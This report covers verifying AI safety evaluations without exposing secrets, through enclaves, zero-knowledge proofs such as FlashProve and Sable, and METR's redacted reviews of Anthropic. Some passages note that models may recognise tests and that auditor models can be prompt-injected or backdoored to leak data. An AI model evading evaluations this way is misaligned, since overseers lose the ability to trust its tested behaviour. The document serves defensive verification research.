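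Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5%, a figure they take from Nvidia and did not measure in the pilot. They say the main obstacle is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those organisations have put in place.

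The other obstacle is that the largest models need many machines. The partners plan to extend the method to clusters of H100s and B200s with encrypted connections. According to the 2024 report, this creates a new way for secrets to leak, because the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal how a model works.

### Limiting what leaves the enclave

An enclave protects only what stays inside it. The output goes to someone, and hidden code could use it to smuggle out a secret. If an output has *N* possible values, it can carry at most log₂ *N* bits of information, however cleverly someone encodes it. For a test with 600 prompts, the limits are:

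| Output | Most it can carry |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 bit |
| The number of compliant answers, from 0 to 600 | 9.2 bits |
| A grade of "complied" or "refused" for each prompt | 600 bits, or 75 bytes |
| The text of the answers, at 1,000 tokens each | About 2.4 megabytes |

(The last row assumes four one-byte characters per token.)

If the developer is allowed to see the result, its redacted code could leak information about the prompts by making the model comply or refuse in a chosen pattern. The total alone could carry about nine bits, barely more than one letter of text. All 600 grades could carry a 75-character sentence from one of the prompts, and if the developer saw the full answers, the code could copy the whole test into them. The pilot avoided this by sending the answers only to AVERI, which already had the prompts. From those answers, AVERI learned roughly as much about the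 model as a paying customer would.

The host may also learn something from how long the GPU runs, because refusals tend to be short. The two sides can reduce this leak by running the prompts in large batches and releasing everything at the end.

### Looking inside the model

Output control becomes much harder when the evaluator wants to study the model's internal calculations as well as its answers. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators will soon need such access, because a model can recognise a test without showing it in its written reasoning. One technique is steering, in which the evaluator changes the model's activations (the numbers that pass from one layer to the next) while the model writes. If the model normally complied with 12 of 600 requests (2.0%), but with 40 after the evaluator suppressed the internal pattern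 associated with being tested, the 2.0% would be a poor guide to its behaviour with real users.

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, by Tlaie and Farrell (2025), examined how developers could allow this kind of access securely. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a proposal at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, sets out a three-part architecture. An enclave holds the model, a standard interface lets the evaluator request particular internal signals without reading the weights, and everything the evaluator takes away passes through a controlled exit that limits how much anyone could extract. The proposal describes three possible setups, which divide trust differently between the parties. It describes the enclave technology as ready for use, but the interface still has to be built and tested.

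The exit matters because activations take up so much space. A model with 80 layers that each pass on 8,192 numbers, at two bytes per number, produces about 1.3 megabytes of activations per token. Recording all of them for 600 answers of 1,000 tokens each would produce almost 790 gigabytes, while the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 gigabytes at the same precision.

Activations can also reveal weights directly. In the simplest kind of layer, the output is *y* = *Wx*, where *x* is the input and *W* is a table of weights. An evaluator who records *x* and *y* for enough independent inputs can solve for *W*. With 8,192 numbers in *x*, 8,192 such inputs are enough if the recordings are exact. Real models have more complicated layers, which makes the calculation harder, but a developer would be unwise to rely on that.

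A much safer output is a single score for each prompt, such as how strongly the model's activations suggest that it has recognised a test. At two bytes per score, 600 scores are 1.2 kilobytes. But the evaluator has to know in advance what to look for, and researchers often discover a problem by exploring the raw signals. They could explore an open model first and then apply the finished measurement to the secret one, although a pattern found in one model may not exist in another.

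Some outputs are dangerous even when they are small. Input gradients, for example, show which changes to a prompt would most affect the answer, so an attacker could use them to design jailbreaks. A limit on volume alone wouldn't prevent that, so the two sides would also need to agree on which kinds of output to allow.

Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has built a prototype of such a system, with tools for recording activations, calculating gradients and steering the model. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports the prototype's speed on GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, running on eight H200s. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave platform. With ordinary serving software, the protection added 6.7% to the running time. With the tool that records activations, it added 33.4%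 in one set of runs and 38.3% in a second.

The tool has to copy out data between steps, so the software can no longer keep the enclave's overhead low by bundling its commands to the GPU. The percentages also leave out the time added by the tool itself. In the second set of runs, a job took 0.445 seconds with neither the tool nor the protection, and 2.168 seconds with both, almost five times as long. That delay is manageable for 600 prompts. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect that the tool could avoid some of it by sending separate commands only for the layers the evaluator is studying.

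### The auditor in a box

In an "auditor in a box", the enclave holds a language model that reads confidential records and returns only an answer in an agreed form. The two sides first write and sign a plan that specifies the records, every step of the analysis, the exact instructions to the model and the form of the answer. The enclave runs only this plan. A final filter, written in ordinary code, blocks any output that doesn't have the agreed form. The idea is still at the early prototype stage, and no regulator is known to rely on it.

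Suppose a regulator suspects that the developer in the invented example graded its 600 transcripts too leniently. Under the plan, the auditor model could regrade them all using written criteria, and the only output to leave the enclave would be "yes" if fewer than 18 answers complied or "no" otherwise. The regulator would get a second grading without anyone else reading a hazardous answer.

That bit may be wrong. If *k* of *n* answers really complied, and the auditor model recognises a share *s* of them but also wrongly flags a share *f* of the refusals, the number it counts will average

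*sk* + *f*(*n* − *k*)

With *k* = 12, *s* = 90% and *f* = 1%, this comes to 10.8 + 5.9 = 16.7. If the errors are independent, there is a 36% chance that the count reaches 18 and the developer fails, even though its true rate is 2.0%. At *f* = 2%, the average count is 22.6, so an honest developer would usually fail. Automated graders can be much less accurate than this, so the two sides should measure the auditor model's errors on similar transcripts before agreeing on a threshold.

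A developer that wrongly fails an evaluation needs a way to appeal. It could submit further evidence or propose a more precise question, which the model would assess inside the enclave. A dishonest developer could use the same process to try different wordings until the model passes it. A public log of all appeals, including rejected ones, would expose these repeated attempts.

Someone can also manipulate the auditor model by hiding instructions in the records it reads, such as "count this answer as a refusal". This is called prompt injection. Safety transcripts are a particular problem because many of their prompts are already attempts to manipulate a language model. If the auditor is an open-weight model, both sides can examine it, but the developer can also test injections on its own copy until one works.

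A secret auditor model would be harder to manipulate, but the developer would have to trust whoever supplied it. The supplier could design the model to leak information through deliberate mistakes, such as raising a false alarm whenever the records mention a certain training method. Using several models from different suppliers and releasing only the majority verdict would make such leaks more difficult.

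Even honest one-bit answers can together reveal much more than one bit. A regulator could use ten questions to find the exact number of compliant answers, first asking whether it is above 300 and then halving the remaining range with each question. With one question per transcript, it could recover all 600 grades. The plan therefore needs a limit on the total number of questions, similar to a privacy budget.

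The auditor model also can't verify that the records it receives are genuine. The enclave can check transcripts against hashes that the developer published at the time of the test. For records that grow every day, such as training logs, connecting the enclave directly to the developer's systems would be safer than letting the developer choose what to upload. Human auditors would then have to check periodically that the connection still leads to the real logs and that the developer hasn't moved the relevant work to a system the enclave can't access.

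## Zero-knowledge proofs that a hidden model gave the recorded answers

Unlike a result from an enclave, a zero-knowledge proof does not require an outsider to trust the chip maker, its firmware or whoever guards the machine. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) defines such a proof as a way for one party, the prover, to convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true without revealing anything beyond the proof itself. Here the developer is the prover, and the statement is "weights with this commitment, given this input, produce this output."

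Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the statement to be proved as *y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*), where *W* is the weights, *x* the prompt, *r* a random seed that the developer did not choose, *y* the answer, and *F* the procedure that runs the model. The verifier receives everything except *W*, plus a public commitment to *W* and the proof, and can check the proof years later on an ordinary computer.

The developer still has to run the model on *x*, so it sees every prompt. A separate evaluator who wants to hide 600 requests from the developer needs an enclave.

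### Turning a model into equations

One small part of a layer in a language model might take four inputs (1, 2, 3 and 4), multiply them by four weights (2, 5, 3 and 6) and add the results:

1 × 2 + 2 × 5 + 3 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 45

The model then rounds the sum or applies some other function to it. Suppose it divides by 4 and drops the remainder, which gives 11. The prover supplies the quotient *q* and the remainder *s* as extra hidden values, and proves two conditions:

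45 = 4*q* + *s*, and *s* is 0, 1, 2 or 3

For a more complicated function, a public table lists every allowed input-output pair, and the prover shows that its pair is in the table.

Proof systems do this arithmetic modulo a prime number, so numbers start again from zero when they reach that prime, like hours on a clock. Modulo 97, *q* = 84 and *s* = 0 also satisfy both conditions, because 4 × 84 = 336 = 3 × 97 + 45. A dishonest developer could therefore claim that the result was 84. A third condition, that *q* is at most 23, prevents this because 4*q* + *s* can then never reach 97.

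Solberg's system, Sable, uses a prime close to 2³¹. A sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can already reach 2²⁹, so every step needs limits of this kind. The proof also requires many equations. For one text of 16,384 tokens and a 32-billion-parameter model, the prover commits to about 600 billion hidden values and looks up about 700 billion table entries.

### A sumcheck by hand

The verifier can't recompute the sum of 45 because it doesn't know the weights, and a real layer has far too many terms anyway. The sumcheck protocol, from 1992, reduces checking the whole sum to a check at one random point.

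The four inputs are placed at the corners of a square, where *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1. The formula *a*(*x*, *y*) = 1 + 2*x* + *y* gives the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 at the corners (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). At the same corners, *w*(*x*, *y*) = 2 + *x* + 3*y* gives the weights 2, 5, 3 and 6. Both formulas also have values away from the corners, which the protocol uses. All arithmetic is modulo 97.

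1. The developer claims that *a* × *w*, added up over the four corners, is 45.
2. It adds up over *y* only and sends the result as a formula in *X*: *g*<sub>1</sub>(*X*) = 12 + 17*X* + 4*X*². The verifier checks that *g*<sub>1</sub>(0) + *g*<sub>1</sub>(1) = 12 + 33 = 45.
3. The verifier picks a random number, say 5, and calculates *g*<sub>1</sub>(5) = 197, which is 3 modulo 97. The developer now has to show that *a*(5, *y*) × *w*(5, *y*) adds up to 3 over *y* = 0 and *y* = 1.
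4. The developer sends *g*<sub>2</sub>(*Y*) = 77 + 40*Y* + 3*Y*². The verifier checks that *g*<sub>2</sub>(0) + *g*<sub>2</sub>(1) = 77 + 120 = 197, which is again 3.
5. The verifier picks another random number, say 8, and calculates *g*<sub>2</sub>(8) = 589, which is 7 modulo 97.
6. The verifier works out *a*(5, 8) = 19 from the inputs. The developer states that *w*(5, 8) = 31 and proves that this value fits the committed weights. Since 19 × 31 = 589, the verifier accepts.

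If the developer had claimed 46, it would have needed a different first formula to pass the check in step 2, such as 12 + 18*X* + 4*X*². At *X* = 5 this formula gives 8, while the true value is 3, so the developer would have another false claim to defend in the next round. Two different formulas of this type are equal at no more than two points, so a false claim survives each round with probability at most 2/97, or about 4% over both rounds. Sable draws its random numbers from a set of about 2¹²⁴, which makes the chance negligible. Each additional round doubles the number of terms the protocol can handle, so a million terms take 20 rounds.

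In a deeper layer, the verifier doesn't know the inputs either, because they are the previous layer's outputs. The prover must then prove the value of *a* at the random point, and repeats this process backwards through the layers to the prompt.

Two changes turn this exchange into a file that anyone can check. The developer derives the "random" numbers by hashing its messages so far, so it can't choose them and doesn't need a live verifier. It also has to mask its messages, since values such as *w*(5, 8) = 31 reveal something about the weights. Sable leaves out the masking, so it isn't zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 Sable proofs would together reveal a model's weights, and recommends Sable for open-weight models.

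### From single answers to a score

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) applied such proofs to benchmark results in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that the prover sends in a single message. In their method, the developer proves that the model produced the outputs recorded for a dataset, then combines the proofs into an attestation that a model with fixed, private weights reached a stated score. They demonstrated the method on a sample of real models. The inputs were public, so anyone could check the attestation.

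The requests in the 12-of-600 example are confidential. A reviewer with permission to read the transcripts could still check 600 proofs, confirm that they all refer to the same commitment, grade the answers and count. This reviewer would not need the weights. To convince the public, the developer would have to prove a larger statement in which the transcripts are hidden too: there are weights *W* and 600 records (*x*<sub>i</sub>, *y*<sub>i</sub>) that match the published commitments, such that

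*y*<sub>i</sub> = *F*(*W*, *x*<sub>i</sub>, *r*<sub>i</sub>) for every *i*, and Σ *G*(*x*<sub>i</sub>, *y*<sub>i</sub>) = 12

The grader *G* gives 1 for "complied" and 0 for "refused". If *G* is a language model, the developer also has to prove 600 runs of the grader, and in each run the grading instructions, the prompt and the answer must together fit within the proof system's length limit.

Even this larger proof would show only that the stated grader counted 12. Like an enclave's attestation, it wouldn't show that the grades were right or that the requests were fair.

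### FlashProve

Until 2026, such proofs were impractical for the largest models. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026), gives figures for an earlier open-source system, VerInf, on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter open-weight model from Meta. Proving the calculation for 1,000 tokens took 14.3 hours on a small desktop machine. The proof was 93.6 gigabytes and took 17.7 hours to check.

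On November 2, 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which the company developed with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. They tested it on a 4-bit version of the same Llama model, using one H100. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, report these results:

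| | FlashProve |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
| Proving speed | About 110 tokens per second, in batches of 24 requests |
| GPU time compared with ordinary inference | About 72 times as much, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested |
| Size of a proof | 18.78 MB |
| Checking a proof | 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads, 21 seconds on one |

Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token, and the work of proving grows with that number rather than its total parameter count. The program also loads the weights in pieces from system memory, so one 80-gigabyte GPU is enough if the machine also has about 290 gigabytes of system memory. By comparison, a well-configured enclave adds only a few percent of overhead to running a model.

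Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that the 72 and 94 are ratios to prefill, the stage in which a model reads text it already has. Writing an answer token by token usually takes more GPU time per token than reading it, so the ratios to the total GPU time needed to produce an answer are probably lower.

### What one proof covers

By default, a FlashProve proof does not cover the whole answer, although the headline of Constantin (2026), *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, suggests that it does. According to Solberg, each proof concerns a window of up to 1,024 tokens and checks only the token that the model rates most likely to come next. The rest of the window is input. The speed of 110 tokens per second counts all the tokens in the window, so the system confirms only about one new token every nine seconds.

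A dishonest developer could exploit this by writing a refusal itself, putting it in the context window after a hazardous request, and truthfully proving that the committed model would continue the text with a particular token. The proof would be valid even though the model never wrote the refusal.

The developer can cover a whole answer in two ways. It can make a separate proof for each token, with a window that ends just before that token. Or it can use an optional setting that checks every token of a stored answer in one proof, but with a looser test than whether each token was the most likely one. The looser the test, the less this setting proves. For a borderline request, the first word of a refusal and the first word of a compliant answer may both be quite likely, so a loose test could accept either.

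We assume that answers to the 600 requests are 500 tokens long, since much longer ones might not fit into the window with their prompts. We also assume that every batch of 24 takes as long as a batch of full windows, about 221 to 226 seconds, and that an H100 costs $3 an hour.

| What the developer proves | Proofs | Time on one H100 | Cost | Total size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token of each answer | 600 | 1.6 hours | $5 | 11 GB |
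| The first ten tokens of each answer | 6,000 | 15.5 hours | $47 | 113 GB |
| All 500 tokens of each answer | 300,000 | 32 days | $2,300 | 5.6 TB |

With the looser setting, 600 proofs would cover every token. If each took no longer than a default proof, the whole test would cost about $5. Checking the 600 proofs one after another would take 2 hours and 50 minutes. A single thread can check a proof in 21 seconds, so a computer with 24 threads might check 24 at a time and finish in about nine minutes.

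The middle row is less useful than it looks. Ten tokens are usually enough to recognise the start of a refusal, but the model can still give the instructions afterwards.

A developer can also cut an answer off before its hazardous part, because FlashProve accepts the shortened text as an answer. A reviewer could guard against this by asking for one more proof per answer, showing that the model's most likely next token is the end-of-reply marker.

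Sable proves the whole answer exactly, including where it stops and how the seed determined each random choice. A proof for 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model takes 92.5 seconds and costs 6.4 cents, so 600 proofs would take about 15 hours and cost $38. Each proof is 134.8 mebibytes and takes 19 seconds to check. But the weights would leak over time, so a developer with a secret model can't safely rely on Sable. Solberg works for MoonMath.ai, which developed Sable, so he or she has a reason to point out FlashProve's gaps. The speed and proof size Solberg gives for FlashProve agree with the press reports.

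### An integer copy of the model

Proofs need exact arithmetic, so FlashProve and Sable both replace the usual floating-point model, whose rounding can vary between runs, with a slightly different copy that uses only integers. On two sets of text, the most likely next token in FlashProve's integer model differed from that in the 16-bit version at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. For Sable's integer copy of Qwen2.5-32B, the figure was 13.7%.

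Test scores changed less. Sable's copy of Qwen2.5-32B scored 81.8% on a multiple-choice knowledge test, compared with 83.2% for the original. But its integer copy of another model, Qwen3-32B, answered in a different style. On 1,319 arithmetic problems, the copy began 527 answers by thinking aloud, while the original began 92 that way. The share of correct answers fell by only 1.7 percentage points, so the score alone barely reflects the change in style.

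A model's tendency to refuse could shift in the same way. Solberg didn't test for this, and reports that FlashProve's developers ran no task benchmarks. If the developer in the example proves its result with an integer copy, the figure of 12 of 600 would apply to customers only if they received that same copy.

FlashProve's default check also assumes greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely token. Commercial services usually choose at random among the likely ones. Suppose the first token of the answer to some request has a 60% chance of starting a refusal and a 40% chance of starting a compliant answer. Greedy decoding gives a refusal every time, while about four in ten customers would get the start of a compliant answer. A proved count of 12 could be accurate and still understate how often the product complies.

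Another problem, raised by Song, is that an honest company may serve the ordinary floating-point model and later find that the integer copy would have given a different answer, so it can't produce a proof. In a safety test, a dishonest developer could use this as an excuse for missing proofs of embarrassing answers. The rules should therefore treat every request without a valid proof as one the model complied with.

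### What the Lean proofs cover

FlashProve writes out its protocol in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and proves three properties. Completeness means an honest prover can convince the verifier. Soundness means the verifier has only a negligible chance of accepting a false statement. Zero-knowledge means the proof reveals nothing about the weights.

The release includes two verifiers, a fast one in C++ and a slow one in Lean. According to Pogorelec, the Lean work shows that the slow verifier accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof, but nobody has proved that they always will. Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system, so someone has to read the Lean statements and compare them with the paper and the code.

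The proving program is not formally verified. This matters more to the developer than to outsiders. A faulty prover can't make a sound verifier accept a false answer, but it could fail to produce proofs, or mask the weights badly and leak them. An outsider worried about the C++ code can also check a few important proofs with the Lean verifier.

### Cheaper checks for someone who has the weights

A reviewer whom the developer trusts with the weights doesn't need a proof. Running all 600 recorded answers through the model takes roughly a seventieth of the GPU time needed to prove them. The reviewer can also rerun only a random sample, chosen as in a spot check of committed records. If 12 of the 600 transcripts were invented, a sample of 60 would again have a 72% chance of including at least one of them.

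Honest answers can also differ between runs, and activation fingerprints allow for this. In TOPLOC, as summarised by Solberg, the developer's software records a hash of certain features of the model's activations as the model runs. The reviewer then feeds the recorded text through a trusted copy of the model and checks whether the features roughly match. The check allows small rounding differences but should fail if the developer used a different model. *DiFR* makes a similar comparison using the model's predictions for each token.

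Song notes that these methods require the weights, the random seed, and the complete text the model received, including hidden instructions. A regulator's laboratory might have all three, but a customer or journalist wouldn't. Fingerprints are also statistical, so changes small enough to look like rounding can go undetected.

Random sampling can also make zero-knowledge proofs faster. The developer could prove every token of only 60 answers, chosen by a randomness beacon. With FlashProve's default check, this would take a little over three days instead of 32, and nobody else would need the weights.

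Song's own proposal takes samples at a finer level. FlashProve-Next lets the service run its normal floating-point model and afterwards proves a random selection of the calculation steps, allowing for rounding. If a share σ of the work is wrong, *k* samples catch it with probability

1 − (1 − σ)<sup>*k*</sup>

Song uses 315 samples by default because a dishonest company could retry in private until the samples missed its violations. Even so, the default settings guarantee detection only when at least half of the work, or half of the tokens in an answer, break the rules. That may be enough to expose a company that secretly runs a cheaper model, but it is far too loose for a safety test, because changing a few tokens can turn a compliant answer into a refusal. Lowering this threshold from half to 10% takes 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much proving work. The prototype is also at an early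 stage, and one proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU.

### The committed model and the deployed one

A proof ties an answer to a committed model, but the developer could still serve customers a different one. FlashProve could help show that the models match if customers also received proofs. If those proofs and the ones from the safety test referred to the same commitment, the same weights would have produced both sets of answers. According to Razzaq, Anthropic's suggested uses include letting regulators enforce a rule that companies serve only approved models.

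Proving every answer would take more than 70 times the normal GPU time, so anyone is unlikely to do it. But a regulator could choose which answers must be proved, at random, after the company had sent and committed to them. On FlashProve's figures, proving one in 1,000 would add about 7% to 9% to the GPU time. If the company used a different model for 1% of requests, a random sample of 300 answers would have a 95% chance of including at least one from that model. For now, FlashProve can't do this for ordinary commercial services, which use floating-point arithmetic, random sampling and texts much longer than 1,024 tokens.

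Checking that the weights match would also miss the filters and standing instructions around the model. Song's design commits to the hidden instructions together with the weights. But Song says the proof shows that the company holds a valid calculation for the answer, not which machine carried it out. The company could run a more permissive model on other machines, for its own staff or for customers who never ask for proofs, and every proof it published would still be valid.

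## Trusted reviewers, certificates and redacted reports

AI developers rarely support a safety claim with a proof or an enclave. More often they show the confidential evidence to a few outsiders, who then publish their conclusions. This needs no special technology, and a human reviewer can judge things that a program can't, such as whether a test was any good. But everyone else has to trust that the reviewer is honest and skilled, and that the developer let the reviewer publish what mattered.

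### Certifying a match

Economists who work with tax or health records have a narrow version of this method. Pérignon, Gadouche and colleagues (2019), in *Certify reproducibility with confidential data*, describe how it works in France, where researchers analyse government files inside a secure data centre called CASD and can't take the data away. An independent agency, cascad, certifies their results:

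1. The author sends cascad the paper and the code behind it.
2. The data centre copies the author's workspace, with the same data and software, and opens the copy to a cascad reviewer who has permission to use the data.
3. The reviewer runs the code and compares the output with the tables and figures in the paper.
4. The agency issues a certificate that grades how closely they match. A journal can rely on it without seeing the data.

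Honest researchers often fail this kind of check. In *Computational Reproducibility in Finance* (2024), Pérignon, Akmansoy and colleagues tested the code of 168 research teams that had answered the same six questions from the same trading data. Rerunning the code gave exactly the reported answer only 52% of the time, and the teams had overestimated how reproducible their own work was.

To certify the 12 of 600 result, an agency would check the sealed files against the manifest, run count.py on the grades and confirm that the output is 12. That would take an afternoon, and the reviewer wouldn't have to read any hazardous answers. The certificate would cover only the recomputation. The French arrangement also has an advantage that AI evaluations lack, because the government bodies that hold the data seldom care what a paper concludes, whereas an AI developer supplies both the data and the claim.

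### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Reviewers of AI companies usually have to do more than confirm a match. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026, is about how much faster Anthropic is improving its models and how much of the speedup is due to AI. A script could not answer these questions, so METR had to weigh many kinds of evidence.

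According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's review ran from August 12 to October 29, took the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time METR employees and included about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic let it see, which includes training measurements, the computing power used in each area, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor got a chance to try the unreleased models (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR could therefore recompute trends from Anthropic's scores but couldn't confirm the scores by running the models itself.

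METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it said a speedup near 1.3x or 3x would not have been surprising. Brinsa notes that the team was not unanimous.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment. In return, METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

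METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Together, the table and the notes in the text describe every redaction that was important to the conclusions. Some descriptions are vague because METR found it hard to explain certain redactions without revealing what they hid.

### What readers can still check

The main public evidence is a trend in Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 the score had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier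 scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

A reader with only this trend could argue for almost no acceleration or for a nearly threefold one. METR's confidence in "about twice" also rests on evidence it could not show. Its guess that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the current speed-up likewise rests partly on hidden evidence for and against other causes.

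Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow progress down, and he reads METR as implying that the full case is stronger than the public one. That may be right, but outsiders cannot test it. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remain very uncertain about it. A second reviewer with the same access might therefore have reached a different figure.

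METR acknowledged, in a passage Brinsa quotes, that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up.

The qualifications tend to disappear as a conclusion spreads. In a one-sentence summary, AP (2026) described Anthropic as developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", which leaves out both the wide range and the restriction to well-specified tasks. Without those qualifications, readers who can't see the evidence have little to correct the impression with.

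### The public wording and the private estimate

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

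The public sentence was consistent with the central estimate, and Anthropic's belief that the estimate was on the high side gave the sentence some support. But it made a close and uncertain call sound clear. The developer in the invented example would do the same if it announced that its model "stays below 3%" after estimating the rate at 2.95% in a private memo and noting there that it might well be higher. No published number is wrong, so a hash or recomputed table would not reveal the problem, and someone has to read both documents to find it.

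The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review came out together with the acceleration assessment, months after the period it covered. On November 10, in an amended filing for its share offering, Anthropic said that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

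### Missing evidence without a black bar

An earlier review shows that a reviewer can accept a conclusion and still reject the published argument for it. In May, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models carried a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. But it found the evidence in Anthropic's February report inadequate, and said that with only that evidence it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

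METR also found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey about their use of the model had counted one missing response as a negative one. A single answer can matter in a small sample, and METR had separate doubts about the survey because its sample was small and its questions were too coarse. A member of the public who saw only the summary could not have found the counting error.

The February report contained no marked redactions for METR to comment on, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out. A company can therefore omit most of the supporting evidence from a report without marking any redactions. If the developer in the example wrote that "further internal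 tests confirmed the result", readers would have no more evidence to examine than if it had blacked out a page.

Reviewers also change the documents they review. In 2025, METR commented on drafts of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk. The problems listed in its review fell from 17 minor and six significant to nine minor and three significant, partly because Anthropic fixed some of them. This improved the published report, but readers saw less of what had been wrong with the drafts. For the February report, METR published both its original review and an updated one, explained the differences, and recommended reading the original.

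### Who decides what gets published

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence". On October 13, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The report relies on two unnamed people familiar with the talks.

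Two days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic has no veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis, according to the headline of 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) emphasises that the company can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

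These accounts are compatible, because control over conclusions is different from control over evidence. A developer can leave every sentence of a reviewer's verdict alone and remove the figures that would let readers judge it. METR's published work shows how the terms have varied:

| Review | What the developer controlled | What METR could tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | OpenAI reviewed the report before publication | A list of the kinds of material removed, and that none of it affected the conclusions or tone |
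| METR's first Frontier Risk Report, covering four companies | Each company approved which of its non-public evidence could appear | Its own findings, with no editorial control by the companies |
| Acceleration at Anthropic | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | Whether it had done so, and whether findings depended on the missing material |

Sato, a METR employee, gave the list for GPT-5 in reply to a question online. It included details of a checklist OpenAI had answered and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. Sato thought such a review by the company was reasonable for a public document that was not meant to serve as robust formal oversight. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR first wrote private reports for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, one for each company, and then asked what it could disclose.

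The companies have two main reasons for secrecy. Anthropic says some safety information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power. Reuters adds that the companies fear evaluators' staff could take secrets to a rival.

The commercial reason for redaction is harder to dismiss here than in most industries. If a description of how Anthropic speeds up its research helped other companies do the same, publishing it could increase the risk that METR was studying. But the company that gains from the secrecy also decides which passages qualify for it. Reviewers often need information about computing power. METR, for example, had to look at it to rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap between trade secrets and evidence about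 risk can lead to arguments and redactions.

### The case for public evidence

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that reviewers should publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Cotra thinks the study of how people might lose control of AI is so young that most company claims about it are too vague to verify, and that the field first needs far more concrete evidence. If reviewers published such evidence, outside scientists would still have to trust that an evaluator was not lying, but they could form their own views on the difficult scientific questions.

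Companies would benefit from publication too, because they rarely share details privately and learn about each other's safety methods mostly from public documents. Publication would also bring in scientists who have less to gain from fast development than the companies' employees do, and it would let readers judge the evaluators. If a reviewer publishes only a verdict, readers can't tell a careful investigation from a friendly one, so a company can safely hire a friendly reviewer.

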